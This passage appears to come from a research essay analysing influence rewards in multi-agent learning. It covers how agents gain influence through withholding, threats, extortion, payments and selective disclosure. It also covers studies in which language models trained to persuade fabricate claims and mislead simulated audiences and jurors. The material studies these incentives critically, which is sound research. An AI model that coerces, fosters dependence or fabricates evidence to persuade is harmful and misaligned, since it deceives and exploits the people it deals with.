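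## Gaining influence by withholding, threatening and paying

An influencee responds to the influencer only if the influencer controls something the influencee needs, such as food, safety or information. Suppose the influencee can do A or B, and A is worth m more to it. If that stays true whatever the influencer does, the influencee always chooses A and the influence reward is zero. To earn a reward, the influencer has to make B the better choice on some turns and not on others. It can withhold the benefit of A, threaten to punish the influencee for choosing A, or give the influencee something for choosing B. The change has to be worth more than m to the influencee.

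### Withholding and dependence

Withholding works best when the influencee has no other options, so an influencer can gain by removing the alternatives first. Suppose the influencee has its own apple tree, which gives it 1 apple per step. The influencer controls two dispensers and switches one on at random each step, and that dispenser gives 0.6 apples. The influencee never leaves its tree, so the influencer earns nothing.

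If the influencer cuts the tree down, the influencee has to go to whichever dispenser is on. The influencer then earns 1 bit per step, and the influencee gets 0.6 apples instead of 1. At a discount factor of 0.99, one bit at every later step is worth 99 bits now. With the two Harvest weights from Jaques and colleagues, cutting down the tree would be worth about 22 apples to the influencer (at a weight of 0.224) or about 250 (at 2.521). An influencer that planted a tree for a dependent influencee would likewise give up 99 bits. The reward therefore discourages making other agents self-sufficient.

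In Harvest, a patch that agents strip bare never recovers, so an influencer could strip the patches that another agent relies on and leave it only those within the influencer's reach. No published reports seem to describe influence-rewarded agents doing this, though it would be easy to mistake for ordinary greed.

Dependence isn't always bad for the dependent agent. The river cleaner in Cleanup couldn't see the orchard, so it relied on the influencer for news of apples, which was presumably useful. But the influencer would have lost that influence if the cleaner could have seen the orchard itself. The influence reward therefore gave the influencer some reason to block the cleaner's view and no reason to improve it.

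### Threats and the fining beam

Hughes and colleagues gave the agents in Cleanup and Harvest a beam for fining one another. Firing it takes 1 point from the user and 50 from the target. If the target obeys a threat to fire it, the agent that made the threat can earn full influence without anyone firing.

Suppose there are two patches, and the influencee gets 1 apple per step from the left one and 0.5 from the right, ignoring any competition between the agents for apples. Without interference, it always goes left. Now suppose the influencer goes to one of the patches at random and fires at the influencee if it follows. When the influencer goes right, the influencee goes left and gets 1. When the influencer goes left, the influencee goes right, because it gets 0.5 there and would get 1 − 50 = −49 if it followed.

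The influencee now always goes wherever the influencer isn't, so the influencer earns 1 bit per step. The influencee's average falls from 1 apple to 0.75. Since nobody fires, a researcher who counted shots would conclude that the game was peaceful.

The threat only has to be slightly credible. If the influencee expects a fine with probability p, following the influencer to the left patch is worth 1 − 50p, which is less than 0.5 whenever p is above 1%. So the influencer can leave most disobedience unpunished, much as Schelling's threatener can rely on a small risk of disaster.

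The influence reward gives the influencer a motive to fire, even though firing loses it a point and the disobedience has already happened. If the fine restores obedience, the influencer earns β for each step of it. One step more than makes up for the lost point at the higher Harvest weight, while it takes about five steps at the lower weight. An agent rewarded only for apples might have no reason to carry out the same threat.

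The threat also works only if its target learns. An influencee that has never been hit has no reason to avoid the beam, so the game becomes peaceful only after a period of fines. It is uncertain whether an ordinary learning algorithm would get through that period. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) points out a difficulty with gifts that applies equally to fines. The recipient may change its behaviour only after many rounds of learning over several episodes, while a standard algorithm maximizes the giver's reward within one episode. An influencee that remembers earlier steps could react sooner, which would make threats easier for the influencer to discover.

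Finally, the demand has to vary, since an influencer that always guards the left patch earns nothing.

An agent that coerces another may lose the deal if its target can walk away. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Inter-Agent Influence* that when language-model agents negotiated meeting times as peers, failed negotiations largely offset the gains from coercion.

### Punishment that protects cooperation

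Punishment can also help a group. Hughes and colleagues trained some agents to dislike earning less than their peers, and this gave them a reason to fine agents that took too much. In Harvest, it led to a much larger improvement in the group's apples than a dislike of earning more than others did, even when only one agent in five had it. Hughes and colleagues explain that a fine arrives at the time of the offence, whereas the resulting scarcity comes much later. (The same dislike did not increase cooperation in Cleanup.)

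This is good evidence that threats aren't always harmful, but a weaker defence of the influence reward. The punishers in Harvest had a specific grievance that depended on seeing what the others earned. An agent can earn as much influence reward by making others leave apples for it as by making them leave apples to regrow.

The reward is also higher for arbitrary demands than for dependable rules. An agent that stops the others from taking the last apple in a patch earns nothing once they have learned the rule, though the rule is probably good for the group. If it instead claims a patch at random, it can earn 1 bit every turn.

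### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

A player can also threaten to withhold its own cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting always gives a player a higher payoff in a single round, but in a repeated game each player can respond to the other's earlier choices.

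Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player, X, can use this to fix the relationship between its average score and that of the other player, Y:

s_X − 1 = χ(s_Y − 1)

The 1 is the payoff for mutual defection, and χ is the extortion factor. If χ is 3, X's gain over the mutual defection payoff is three times Y's, whatever Y does.

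X needs to remember only the last round. It starts from a cooperation probability of 1 if it cooperated in that round, or 0 if it defected, and then adds

φ[(X's payoff − 1) − χ(Y's payoff − 1)]

where φ is a small positive number that keeps every probability between 0 and 1. With χ at 3 and φ at 1/26, X's strategy is as follows.

| Last round | X's payoff | Y's payoff | Amount added | X's chance of cooperating next |
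| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | −4/26 | 11/13 |
| Only X cooperated | 0 | 5 | −13/26 | 1/2 |
| Only Y cooperated | 5 | 0 | +7/26 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Press and Dyson prove the relationship with determinants, but a shorter argument also works. Each amount added is the expected change in X's cooperation from one round to the next. Over a whole game, these changes sum to the difference between X's cooperation at the start and at the end, which can't be more than 1, so the average change in a long game is practically zero. Averaging the formula over all rounds therefore gives 0 = φ[(s_X − 1) − χ(s_Y − 1)], which is the relationship above.

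Now suppose Y cooperates in every round. Only two rows of the table can occur, and if X cooperates in a fraction c of rounds, then

c = (11/13)c + (7/26)(1 − c)

which gives c = 7/11. X averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11, or about 3.73 per round. Y averages 3 × 7/11, or about 1.91. If both had always cooperated, each would have received 3.

Y still does best by cooperating. The two scores rise and fall together, so Y can't reduce X's gains without reducing its own, and if Y always defects, both end up at 1. But X can't usefully increase the factor χ without limit, because X's best score approaches 4.33 while Y's approaches 1, leaving Y with almost nothing to gain by cooperating.

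This works best against a Y that adjusts its strategy only to raise its own score. In simulations with an extortion factor of 5, Press and Dyson had Y learn in small steps, and X reached its maximum score in all ten runs they plotted. They write that X can leave its strategy fixed and pay no further attention to the game. A Y that understands that X might change its strategy can refuse to cooperate, which lowers both scores, in the hope of getting better terms. But if X will not change its strategy, refusing cannot get Y better terms.

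People often refuse to give in to extortion. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched volunteers with either an extortioner or a generous partner. The extortioners outscored all their human opponents but earned less than the generous partners because people withheld cooperation. A later experiment, *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), found the opposite when sessions were long and people knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate strategies averaged a higher payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them. People may have seen less point in punishing a computer.

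Extortion also does badly when it becomes common. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* (2026) cites earlier findings that extortionate strategies are unstable in evolving populations. When two extortioners meet, the formula requires each one's gain to be several times the other's. Only a gain of zero satisfies both, so they each get 1.

Successful extortion would earn X no influence reward, because once Y always cooperates, it no longer responds to X's moves. So although extortion shows that an agent can profit by controlling another, it is weak evidence about whether the influence reward would lead to that kind of control.

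### Agents that learn to exploit learners

Press and Dyson derived their strategies algebraically. Learning agents have since found similar ones through opponent shaping, in which an agent learns to steer how another agent learns. The agents described below maximized their own payoff and used influence as a means to it. None of them received a reward for influence itself.

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi et al., 2022) treated an entire repeated game as a single move in a larger game. After each repeated game, the opponent adjusted its policy slightly to improve its own score, and the shaper chose a new policy. Training maximized the shaper's total score over 100 repeated games, so the shaper could accept a lower score early on to make the opponent easier to exploit later.

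In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives −2, the shaper averaged −0.51 against an ordinary learner, which averaged −2.14. Extortion alone could not have pushed the learner's average that low, since a player that always defects never gets less than −2. The shaper began by copying the learner's last move until the learner was cooperating. It then alternated between an extortionate policy and outright defection, and the learner adapted too slowly to protect itself.

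Lu and colleagues also tested the shaper against an opponent that saw the shaper's next policy in advance and calculated a nearly perfect response. Against this opponent, the shaper averaged −0.71 with a policy close to the one Press and Dyson had described. Two shapers trained together mostly cooperated and averaged −1.01.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi et al., 2024) found the same pattern with learning-aware agents, whose memory spanned many episodes and so let them watch their partners learn. These agents extorted ordinary learners, but when they met each other, their extortion turned into cooperation. They learned to cooperate only if their training group also included ordinary learners. Groups of only learning-aware agents remained in mutual defection.

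Meulemans and colleagues then used a two-player version of Cleanup with a beam that temporarily freezes its target. The learning-aware agents got ordinary learners to do more of the cleaning and to fire the beam less often. The ordinary learners still earned more than they did when paired with agents trained with other methods, because there were more apples to share. They were therefore exploited compared with an equal division of the work, but better off than with a less capable partner.

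The next two studies show how much depends on the game. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) trained shapers in a coin game and in a spatial version of the prisoner's dilemma. In the coin game, a player gets 1 for any coin it picks up, but taking a coin of the other player's colour costs that player 2. (Khan and colleagues consider this game a poor test, because very simple strategies can shape opponents in it.)

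Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, used a small language model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. The ordinary learner's input was the rules and the last round, and it updated after every 20 rounds. The shaper's input also included a running count of all past outcomes, and it updated only after the learner had updated five times. The experiments included the prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, where both players do best by hunting a stag together but either can play safe by hunting a hare alone.

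| Study and game | Shaper's score | Learner's score | Two ordinary learners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lu and colleagues, prisoner's dilemma | −0.51 | −2.14 | −1.98 each |
| Khan and colleagues, coin game | 4.63 | −3.35 | 0.47 and 0.26 |
| Khan and colleagues, spatial prisoner's dilemma | 22.44 | 21.49 | 5.56 each |
| Garcia Segura and colleagues, prisoner's dilemma | 3.96 | 0.10 | 1.00 each |
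| Garcia Segura and colleagues, stag hunt | 3.96 | 3.96 | 1.30 each |

Scores are comparable only within a row. In three rows, the learner did worse with a shaper than with another ordinary learner, and in the other two it did much better. The shapers were selfish in every case. In the stag hunt, the shaper did best when the learner also did well, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma the shaper did best when it defected and the learner cooperated.

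Garcia Segura and colleagues also changed the shaper's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma so that mutual cooperation became its best outcome. The learner then averaged 2.86, compared with 0.10 under the original payoffs. This matches the earlier analysis of r = αe + βc, where the influencer's extrinsic reward determines its choice between equally influential acts. The result also means coercion can appear even when β is zero. How an influence reward would change a capable shaper's behaviour is an open question.

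### Paying for influence

Payments can seem more benign than withholding or threats because they can leave the recipient better off. Yang and colleagues gave each agent a learned incentive function, which sets how much reward to give each of the other agents based on their actions. The recipients add these payments to their own rewards and learn from the total. The payer then checks how the recipients' updated behaviour has changed its own extrinsic reward, subtracts the cost of the payments and adjusts its incentive function.

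In the Escape Room game, an agent earns 10 points by leaving through a door, but the door opens only while another agent holds a lever, and that agent loses 1 point. Ordinary learners never solved the game. Pairs of agents that could reward each other came close to the best possible total of 9 points. In the game Cleanup, one agent cleaned the river and received rewards from the other, which collected nearly all the apples.

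When only one agent could pay, the outcome was less equal. Yang and colleagues paired a payer with an ordinary learner in a prisoner's dilemma, and the learner cooperated while the payer defected. With the payoffs that Lu and colleagues later used, the learner gets −3 for cooperating with a defector and −2 for defecting, so any payment above 1 makes cooperation worthwhile. If the payer pays no more than necessary, the learner ends up with about −2 and the payer with about −1. Both would get −2 under mutual defection, so the payer takes almost the whole gain. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their recipients can't refuse a payment, and that preventing an agent from using payments to exploit others remains an open problem.

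An influencer that can either pay or threaten will often do better by threatening. A payment costs the payer each time it works, while a threat costs the threatener only when it fails. In the example of the two patches, the influencer could pay the influencee 0.5 to go right, instead of threatening it, whenever the influencer itself went left. (Strictly, it would have to pay slightly more than 0.5.) With α at 1, the averages per step are:

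| | Influencer's total reward | Influencee's apples, including payments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No attempt to influence | 0 | 1 |
| Payment | β − 0.25 | 1 |
| Obeyed threat | β | 0.75 |

Both methods produce the same influence, but the threat has the advantage of avoiding the payment. That advantage shrinks if the influencee sometimes disobeys, because the influencer loses a point with each fine. Even so, threatening leaves the influencer better off than paying unless the influencee disobeys more than a third of the time when told to go right. This comparison leaves out what the influencer would lose while teaching the influencee to fear the beam, which could be considerable. It also applies only where agents can punish one another.

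A payer can also keep more reward for itself by stopping its payments once the recipient has formed a habit. In *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chelărescu (2021) demonstrated this with the agents designed by Yang and colleagues. He measured exploitation as how much less total reward, including payments, a recipient gets than it would have earned by learning alone. He also reduced the value of the door in Escape Room from 10 to 1.1, and ordinary learners then found it best to stay where they were and score zero.

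With payments, one agent learned to take the door and the other to hold the lever. The agent at the door then stopped paying. Its partner kept going to the lever and ended up with a negative total, when it would have had zero alone. This is the closest these experiments come to withholding, though the payer stopped to save money, not to gain influence. The payer would earn no influence reward from a partner that goes to the lever whether or not it is paid.

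Yang and colleagues found that agents in the original game kept paying the agent at the lever. They suggest that payments can last if agents keep experimenting enough to create a real risk that they will stop cooperating. On that view, a recipient is most likely to keep being paid if it never becomes entirely reliable.

Chelărescu tried letting agents reject payments. This removed the exploitation but also ended the cooperation, because the payer never settled on an offer that its partner would keep accepting. In Cleanup, when agents could not reject payments, the payer lost out. The agent that collected apples paid so much for cleaning that it finished at about −60, while the cleaner finished at about +100. Agents that learned alone each earned about 5. Whenever the payer tried to cut its payments, the cleaner stopped cleaning.

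## Whether a listener's freedom to ignore messages prevents manipulation

Withholding, threats and payments change what the influenced agent gets for its actions. A message only changes what the agent knows, and the agent can always ignore it. Jaques and colleagues argue that rewarding influence through messages therefore avoids non-cooperative influence. In theory, a listener that understands what the messages mean can't do worse on average by hearing them, as long as the speaker has no other power over it. But the listener may not gain anything either, and the influence reward can be higher for a message that is useless to the listener than for a completely honest one.

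### The experiment with messages

Jaques and colleagues had every agent in Cleanup and Harvest send a symbol at each step, which all the others saw at the next step. The symbols had no preset meaning. Each agent had separate policies for moving and choosing symbols. The movement policy learned only from the extrinsic reward e. The symbol policy learned from αe + βc, where c now measured how much the symbol changed the other agents' next actions.

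They argue that nothing compels a listener to respond to a symbol. The listener's movements are trained only on extrinsic reward, so it will respond only if the symbol helps it earn more of that reward. A speaker rewarded for influence therefore has to send useful symbols.

Groups with the influence reward learned faster, and for most of training they collected more reward than groups whose symbols were trained on extrinsic reward alone. In Cleanup, the best setting for α was zero, so those speakers were rewarded only for influence. Such a speaker gains nothing from sending the listener to one place rather than another, so it lacks the usual motive for lying.

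### What the correlations can show

Jaques and colleagues also compared agents across 100 experimental conditions with different settings and random seeds. Agents that were more influenced by messages tended to earn more extrinsic reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Squaring these correlations shows that variation in influence was associated with about 45% of the variation in reward in Cleanup and 12% in Harvest.

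This is some evidence against routine exploitation, since one might expect exploitation to leave the most influenced agents the poorest. But it doesn't show that the messages made anyone richer. Some settings make agents learn better, and an agent that learns well will probably get better at both collecting apples and reading symbols.

Suppose agents in a well-tuned run collect 100 apples each and are influenced by 0.5 bits per step, while agents in a badly tuned run collect 10 and are influenced by 0.1 bits. Suppose also that every agent would have collected 10% more apples without the messages. Influence and reward would be perfectly correlated, even though the messages reduced every agent's reward.

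A better test would be to replace one listener's incoming symbols with random ones during training, changing nothing else, and count the apples that listener collects. Comparing groups with and without the influence reward comes closer to this, but it measures the group's total, so it can't show whether the listeners or the speakers gained.

The agents that Jaques and colleagues trained met repeatedly, so a speaker that sent unreliable symbols would lose its influence as listeners learned to ignore it. The researchers note that this may not hold when agents meet only once.

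### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and the listener can't verify it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a speaker that knows something the listener doesn't and may want a different action from the one the listener would choose. They showed that the speaker, in equilibrium, divides the possible facts into ranges and in effect reports only which range contains the truth.

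For example, suppose the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The listener wants to guess it as closely as possible, and the speaker wants the guess to be 0.1 too high. The speaker can't credibly report the exact number, because it would always have an incentive to exaggerate. But it can credibly say whether the number is above or below 0.3. The listener then guesses the middle of that range, which is 0.65 or 0.15. If the truth is exactly 0.3, the speaker wants a guess of 0.4, which is halfway between those two guesses, so it has no reason to prefer either message. It prefers the higher guess if the truth is above 0.3 and the lower guess if the truth is below 0.3.

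The message reduces the listener's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.031. If the speaker instead wanted the guess to be too high by 0.25 or more, no message would be credible, and the listener would ignore whatever the speaker said. Crawford and Sobel prove, under certain assumptions, that the listener does better as the speaker's and listener's preferences become more similar, provided they settle on the most informative equilibrium.

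The listener never loses on average in these equilibria, for a simple reason. Let u(y, ω) be its payoff from action y when the truth is ω, and let m be the message. Then

E[ max over y of E[u(y, ω) | m] ] ≥ max over y of E[u(y, ω)]

The left side is what the listener gets by choosing its best action after each message, and the right side is what it gets by ignoring them all. The left side can't be smaller, because the listener can always choose the same action after every message. The freedom-to-ignore argument is right about this, but the two sides can be equal.

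### The judge who gains nothing

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives an example in which a prosecutor and a judge start with the same information. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, while the prosecutor gets 1 for every conviction. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run, and the law requires him to report the full result.

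With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time. The prosecutor's best investigation points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent, and it clears the other 40. Half of those incriminated are guilty, so the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting them, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then does what the prosecutor prefers. (He could make her strictly prefer to convict by incriminating slightly fewer innocent people.)

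The judge convicts 60 of the 100 defendants. She is right about the 30 guilty people she convicts and the 40 innocent people she acquits, so her verdicts are still correct 70% of the time. She knows exactly how the investigation works and why the prosecutor chose it. She is free to ignore it, but that would not improve her verdicts.

Her verdict always follows the report, so the mutual information between them is the entropy of the verdict:

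0.6 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.6) + 0.4 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.4) = 0.97 bits

If an investigation revealed the whole truth, the judge would always decide correctly, but she would convict only 30% of defendants and the mutual information would be 0.88 bits. A speaker with the influence reward would therefore earn less for telling her everything.

Unlike the prosecutor, a speaker rewarded only for influence has no preference for convictions. It would receive the highest reward, 1 bit, by getting the judge to convict exactly half of the defendants. The last two rows of the table show two ways to do that.

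| Defendants incriminated, out of 100 | Convictions | Correct verdicts | Influence reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No investigation | 0 | 70 | 0 bits |
| 30 guilty, 0 innocent | 30 | 100 | 0.88 bits |
| 30 guilty, 30 innocent | 60 | 70 | 0.97 bits |
| 30 guilty, 20 innocent | 50 | 80 | 1 bit |
| 25 guilty, 25 innocent | 50 | 70 | 1 bit |

So even a speaker with no motive to mislead has a reason to hold back some of the truth, and the reward doesn't depend on whether the judge benefits. The inequality guarantees the judge only 70 correct verdicts, and it doesn't protect the defendants. Because of the prosecutor's investigation, the judge convicts 30 innocent people who would otherwise have gone free.

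The example depends on the prosecutor being unable to hide or alter the result. If he could report whatever he liked, he would always report guilt, and the judge would learn to ignore him. Agents in a game may still be able to manipulate a listener, even though no law binds them to report honestly. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) identifies a condition under which a sender that experiments privately and chooses which results to show can do as well as one that must report everything. Repeated meetings can have the same effect.

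### Listeners that have to learn

In *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, Lin and Chen (2024) study a speaker that makes no commitment and a listener that learns from past rounds how to respond to each message. They assume the listener has vanishing regret, meaning that over many rounds it does nearly as well on average as it would have done with the best fixed response to each message.

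The speaker can then get close to the prosecutor's result by following the same rule in every round, since the listener learns from experience how much to trust each message. Jaques and colleagues rely on repetition to keep speakers reliable, and it does discourage plain lying. But it also gives a speaker the credibility it needs for the kind of persuasion that leaves the judge no better off.

Some learners can end up worse off for long periods than if they had ignored the messages. Lin and Chen give an example with two equally likely states, A and B. The listener can abstain and get 0, or bet on either state. A correct bet wins 1 on B but almost nothing on A, and a wrong bet on either loses 1. The speaker reports the state honestly for the first half of the game, then swaps the two messages.

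In the second half, a listener that favours whichever action has earned it the most after a given message keeps betting on B when it hears the old message for B. It loses 1 each time, but it gained so much from that bet in the first half that the losses cancel those gains only near the end. After the old message for A, it soon stops betting and abstains. It averages about −0.5 per round in the second half, whereas ignoring the messages and abstaining would have given it 0. Its average over the whole game is about 0, so it still satisfies the condition on regret.

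Lin and Chen prove that a stricter kind of learner prevents this. For each action it took after each message, the learner checks whether always replacing that action with another would have earned a higher reward. In the long run, a speaker can't get more from this learner than it could by committing to a rule in advance. That protects the listener from the swap but still allows the outcome in the courtroom. Their results also assume that only the speaker has private information.

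### Speakers that can punish, and groups of listeners

Kamenica and Gentzkow explicitly rule out speakers that can affect the listener's payoffs, but the agents that send the symbols in Cleanup and Harvest can do this with the fining beam. In the earlier example of two patches, a speaker could name a patch at random and fine the listener for going to the other one. The listener would obey and lose as much as it did when the influencer guarded a patch. It would still be free to ignore the message, but the message would be useful only because it helped the listener avoid a fine.

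The design used by Jaques and colleagues gives some protection against an agent using its beam to enforce its messages. The movement policy controlled the beam and earned nothing for influence, so the influence reward gave the agent no motive for such enforcement. This safeguard is separate from the listener's freedom to ignore messages, and it would disappear if one policy controlled both the symbols and the beam. An agent might still use the beam to get more apples for itself.

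The guarantee can also fail when several agents hear the same message. Suppose four agents in Harvest learn of a patch of apples from the same symbol. Each is better off rushing there than leaving the apples to the others, but together they may strip the patch so that it never recovers. All four could end up with less than if nobody had sent the symbol, and if only one agent ignored it, that agent would do even worse.

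### Language models trained to win over an audience

Experiments with language models test what happens when listeners can't check what they hear and don't learn from the consequences. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models, each with about 8 billion parameters, on three tasks: writing sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, the model being trained wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members with different personalities, and each chose the message they preferred. The model being trained then learned from the majority's choice. In the version shown below, it also learned to predict the audience's comments.

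El and Zou prompted the models to stay truthful. After training, they tested the models on 1,024 new items per task and used GPT-4o to check the outputs for false claims.

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Deceptive messages before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
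| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception increased in five of the six cases. The largest relative increase, 189% for Qwen on social media, was about 3 percentage points. The sales results are much weaker than the percentages make them look. Qwen's misleading pitches rose from about 9 to about 13 out of 1,024, and its win rate barely changed, so there is little sign that deception helped it win customers.

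The results also depended on how El and Zou described the audience. When they used age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, the trained models still won more often and misleading sales pitches still increased on average, but election disinformation didn't. In a separate test, people preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, which shows that the gains in persuasion carried over to humans, but not that the pitches deceived them.

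This audience had less protection than the listeners in Cleanup. It had to choose one of two messages, it never saw the original product description or news story, and it never found out that a phone case or watch cover wasn't made of what the pitch claimed. El and Zou note that real users might punish fabrications because they can use outside knowledge.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, directly rewarded a model for changing a listener's belief. They used records of historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A small language model played the prosecutor, and a larger one played a juror, who stated a probability of conviction after each of three exchanges. They trained only the prosecutor. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so Wei and colleagues could count the claims the prosecutor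 made up.

When a juror's initial probability was 10%, one model raised it by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 after. The other model's average increase went from 37 points to 86. Fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. After training, the models also fabricated more in two settings where they had not been trained, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

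If 10% were an accurate starting point, a rational juror's belief could not rise by 86 points on average. Kamenica and Gentzkow's analysis relies on the fact that a rational listener's beliefs, averaged over all the messages it might hear, must equal its initial belief. Their judge, for instance, assigns guilt a probability of 0.5 after 60% of reports and 0 after the rest, which averages to the initial 0.3. The juror therefore started far too low, was too easily convinced, or both. Wei and colleagues assigned the 10% to make the juror stubborn, so honest evidence could account for some of the rise. The made-up claims could not have helped a juror who understood how often the prosecutor invented things.

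The tactics most strongly associated with a change in belief included fabrication and some legitimate ones, such as logical argument, and the reward didn't distinguish between them. Fabrication wasn't always deliberate, because the models sometimes judged their own invented claims to be true. They also got worse at recognizing fabrications as training went on.

Training the models to recognize fabrications brought their accuracy close to perfect, but they used about as many manipulative tactics as before. Telling them which tactics to avoid helped at first, but the effect faded during training. Penalizing each tactic directly worked better, cutting the number per case by more than half, but it left the models much less persuasive than they were without the penalty. The penalty reduced coercive pressure more than it reduced distortion of the facts. It relied on another model to detect the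 tactics, which is easier when there is a complete list of the evidence.

### Whether lying pays

Training for an outcome doesn't always make models lie more. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), training that favoured a company over its customers did not significantly increase how often models lied to a simulated customer. The customer's initial trust in the model had little effect on how often it lied, but a large effect on whether its lies succeeded. *Evolving Deception* (2026) found that explicit permission to deceive made GPT-5 more deceptive in contests between bidding agents but did not improve its chances of winning.

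Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had language models bargain over groceries when only one side knew the other's price limit. The informed side was consistently misleading and the uninformed side was slightly too trusting, but the uninformed side still got the better deal with all five models tested. It opened with an ambitious offer, and the informed side made concessions. So a dishonest speaker may fail to exploit even a listener who is somewhat too trusting.

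This changed when Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained agents to maximize their own profit. The agents got better deals and became less honest. Training both sides together gave the listener a chance to adapt, which the freedom-to-ignore argument relies on, but it led to aggressive bargaining that favoured the seller and lowered the two sides' combined gains. Since every possible trade in these experiments would have benefited both sides, the loss came from deals they failed to make.

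## Power over another agent as an objective

An agent earns the influence reward only for influence it exerts. Researchers have also built agents that seek the capacity for influence by trying to reach situations where they could change a lot, whether or not they ever do. How such an agent treats others depends on whose control it is trying to increase and what that control is over.

### Empowerment as a channel capacity

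In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) looked for a goal general enough for any animal or robot. They noticed that many things agents seek are valuable because they keep options open. Money gives a person more choices, and high status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates. Players of the board game Othello made a breakthrough in strategy when they discovered the value of having many moves available.

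To measure this, they treated an agent's actions as a signal sent through a channel, and its later sensor readings as the signal received. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

E = max I(A; S), over all possible probabilities p(a)

Here A is the agent's action or sequence of actions, and S is what its sensors register afterwards. The maximum is over all probability distributions of A, so it doesn't depend on how the agent actually behaves.

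If every action has one certain result, empowerment is log₂ of the number of results the agent can tell apart. An agent that can stay put or step in any of four directions has log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, of empowerment in an open space. In a corridor, where walls block two of the steps, it has log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and in a box too small to move in, it has zero. Unreliable actions also reduce empowerment. If each step in the open space fails half the time and leaves the agent where it was, its empowerment falls from 2.32 bits to 1.

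The measure does not depend on whether this control is useful. Klyubin and colleagues note that an agent in total darkness gains empowerment if it can produce a flash that it can see, even if the flash is of no use to it.

An agent that maximizes empowerment need not behave randomly. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment – an Introduction*, stress that the action probabilities used to calculate empowerment differ from those with which the agent acts. The agent calculates how much it could do from each state within reach, then heads for the state with the highest empowerment. For example, it might walk to the middle of a room and stay there.

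### Potential and exercised influence

Transfer empowerment is the same quantity between two agents: the most information that the influencer's actions could carry about the influencee's future state. Van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, used a version that replaces the influencee's state with its next action:

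T = max I(X; Y), over all possible probabilities p(x)

The average influence reward is I(X; Y) under the influencer's actual action probabilities. The main difference is that this kind of transfer empowerment takes the maximum of I(X; Y) over all possible action probabilities, so the average influence reward can't exceed it. For example, an influencer that could open either of two gates but always opens the left one earns no influence reward, while its transfer empowerment is 1 bit.

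Van der Heiden and colleagues chose potential influence so that an agent can stick to a good policy once it has found one.

However, the change leaves the incentive to create dependence in place. Cutting down the influencee's apple tree, as in the earlier example, would raise transfer empowerment from 0 to 1 bit, and the influencer could now keep the reward without switching between its dispensers.

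The result also depends on whether the measure uses the influencee's state or its actions. Suppose a prisoner can only stand still in a cell, and a guard can turn the heating on or off. The guard can't change what the prisoner does, so both the influence reward and the action version of transfer empowerment are zero. But the heating changes the prisoner's state, so the state version is 1 bit, and by that measure the guard has power over the prisoner even though the prisoner has no choices left.

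Van der Heiden and colleagues use the transfer empowerment bonus to train the influenced agent to stay responsive when its partner's behaviour changes. They report faster learning and more success in three cooperative tasks, some of which used a related bonus for the agents' joint control over their surroundings. They acknowledge that empowerment doesn't distinguish good reactions from bad ones, and they rely on the task reward to do that. All the agents shared that reward, so these experiments couldn't show one agent using its power at another's expense.

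The influencee also benefits from being open to influence. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's plasticity as how far its observations can shape its actions, and proves that this equals the environment's empowerment over the agent. Other agents are part of that environment. An influencee without plasticity would be safe from manipulation but unable to learn.

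Abel and colleagues show that an agent's plasticity and empowerment can conflict. The mutual information between its actions and observations is exactly the sum of the information flowing from actions to observations, which is its empowerment, and the information flowing from observations to actions, which is its plasticity. With two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, this sum is at most 1 bit per step. If empowerment accounts for the whole bit, the agent's observations can't affect its actions.

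### Whose control, and over whose future

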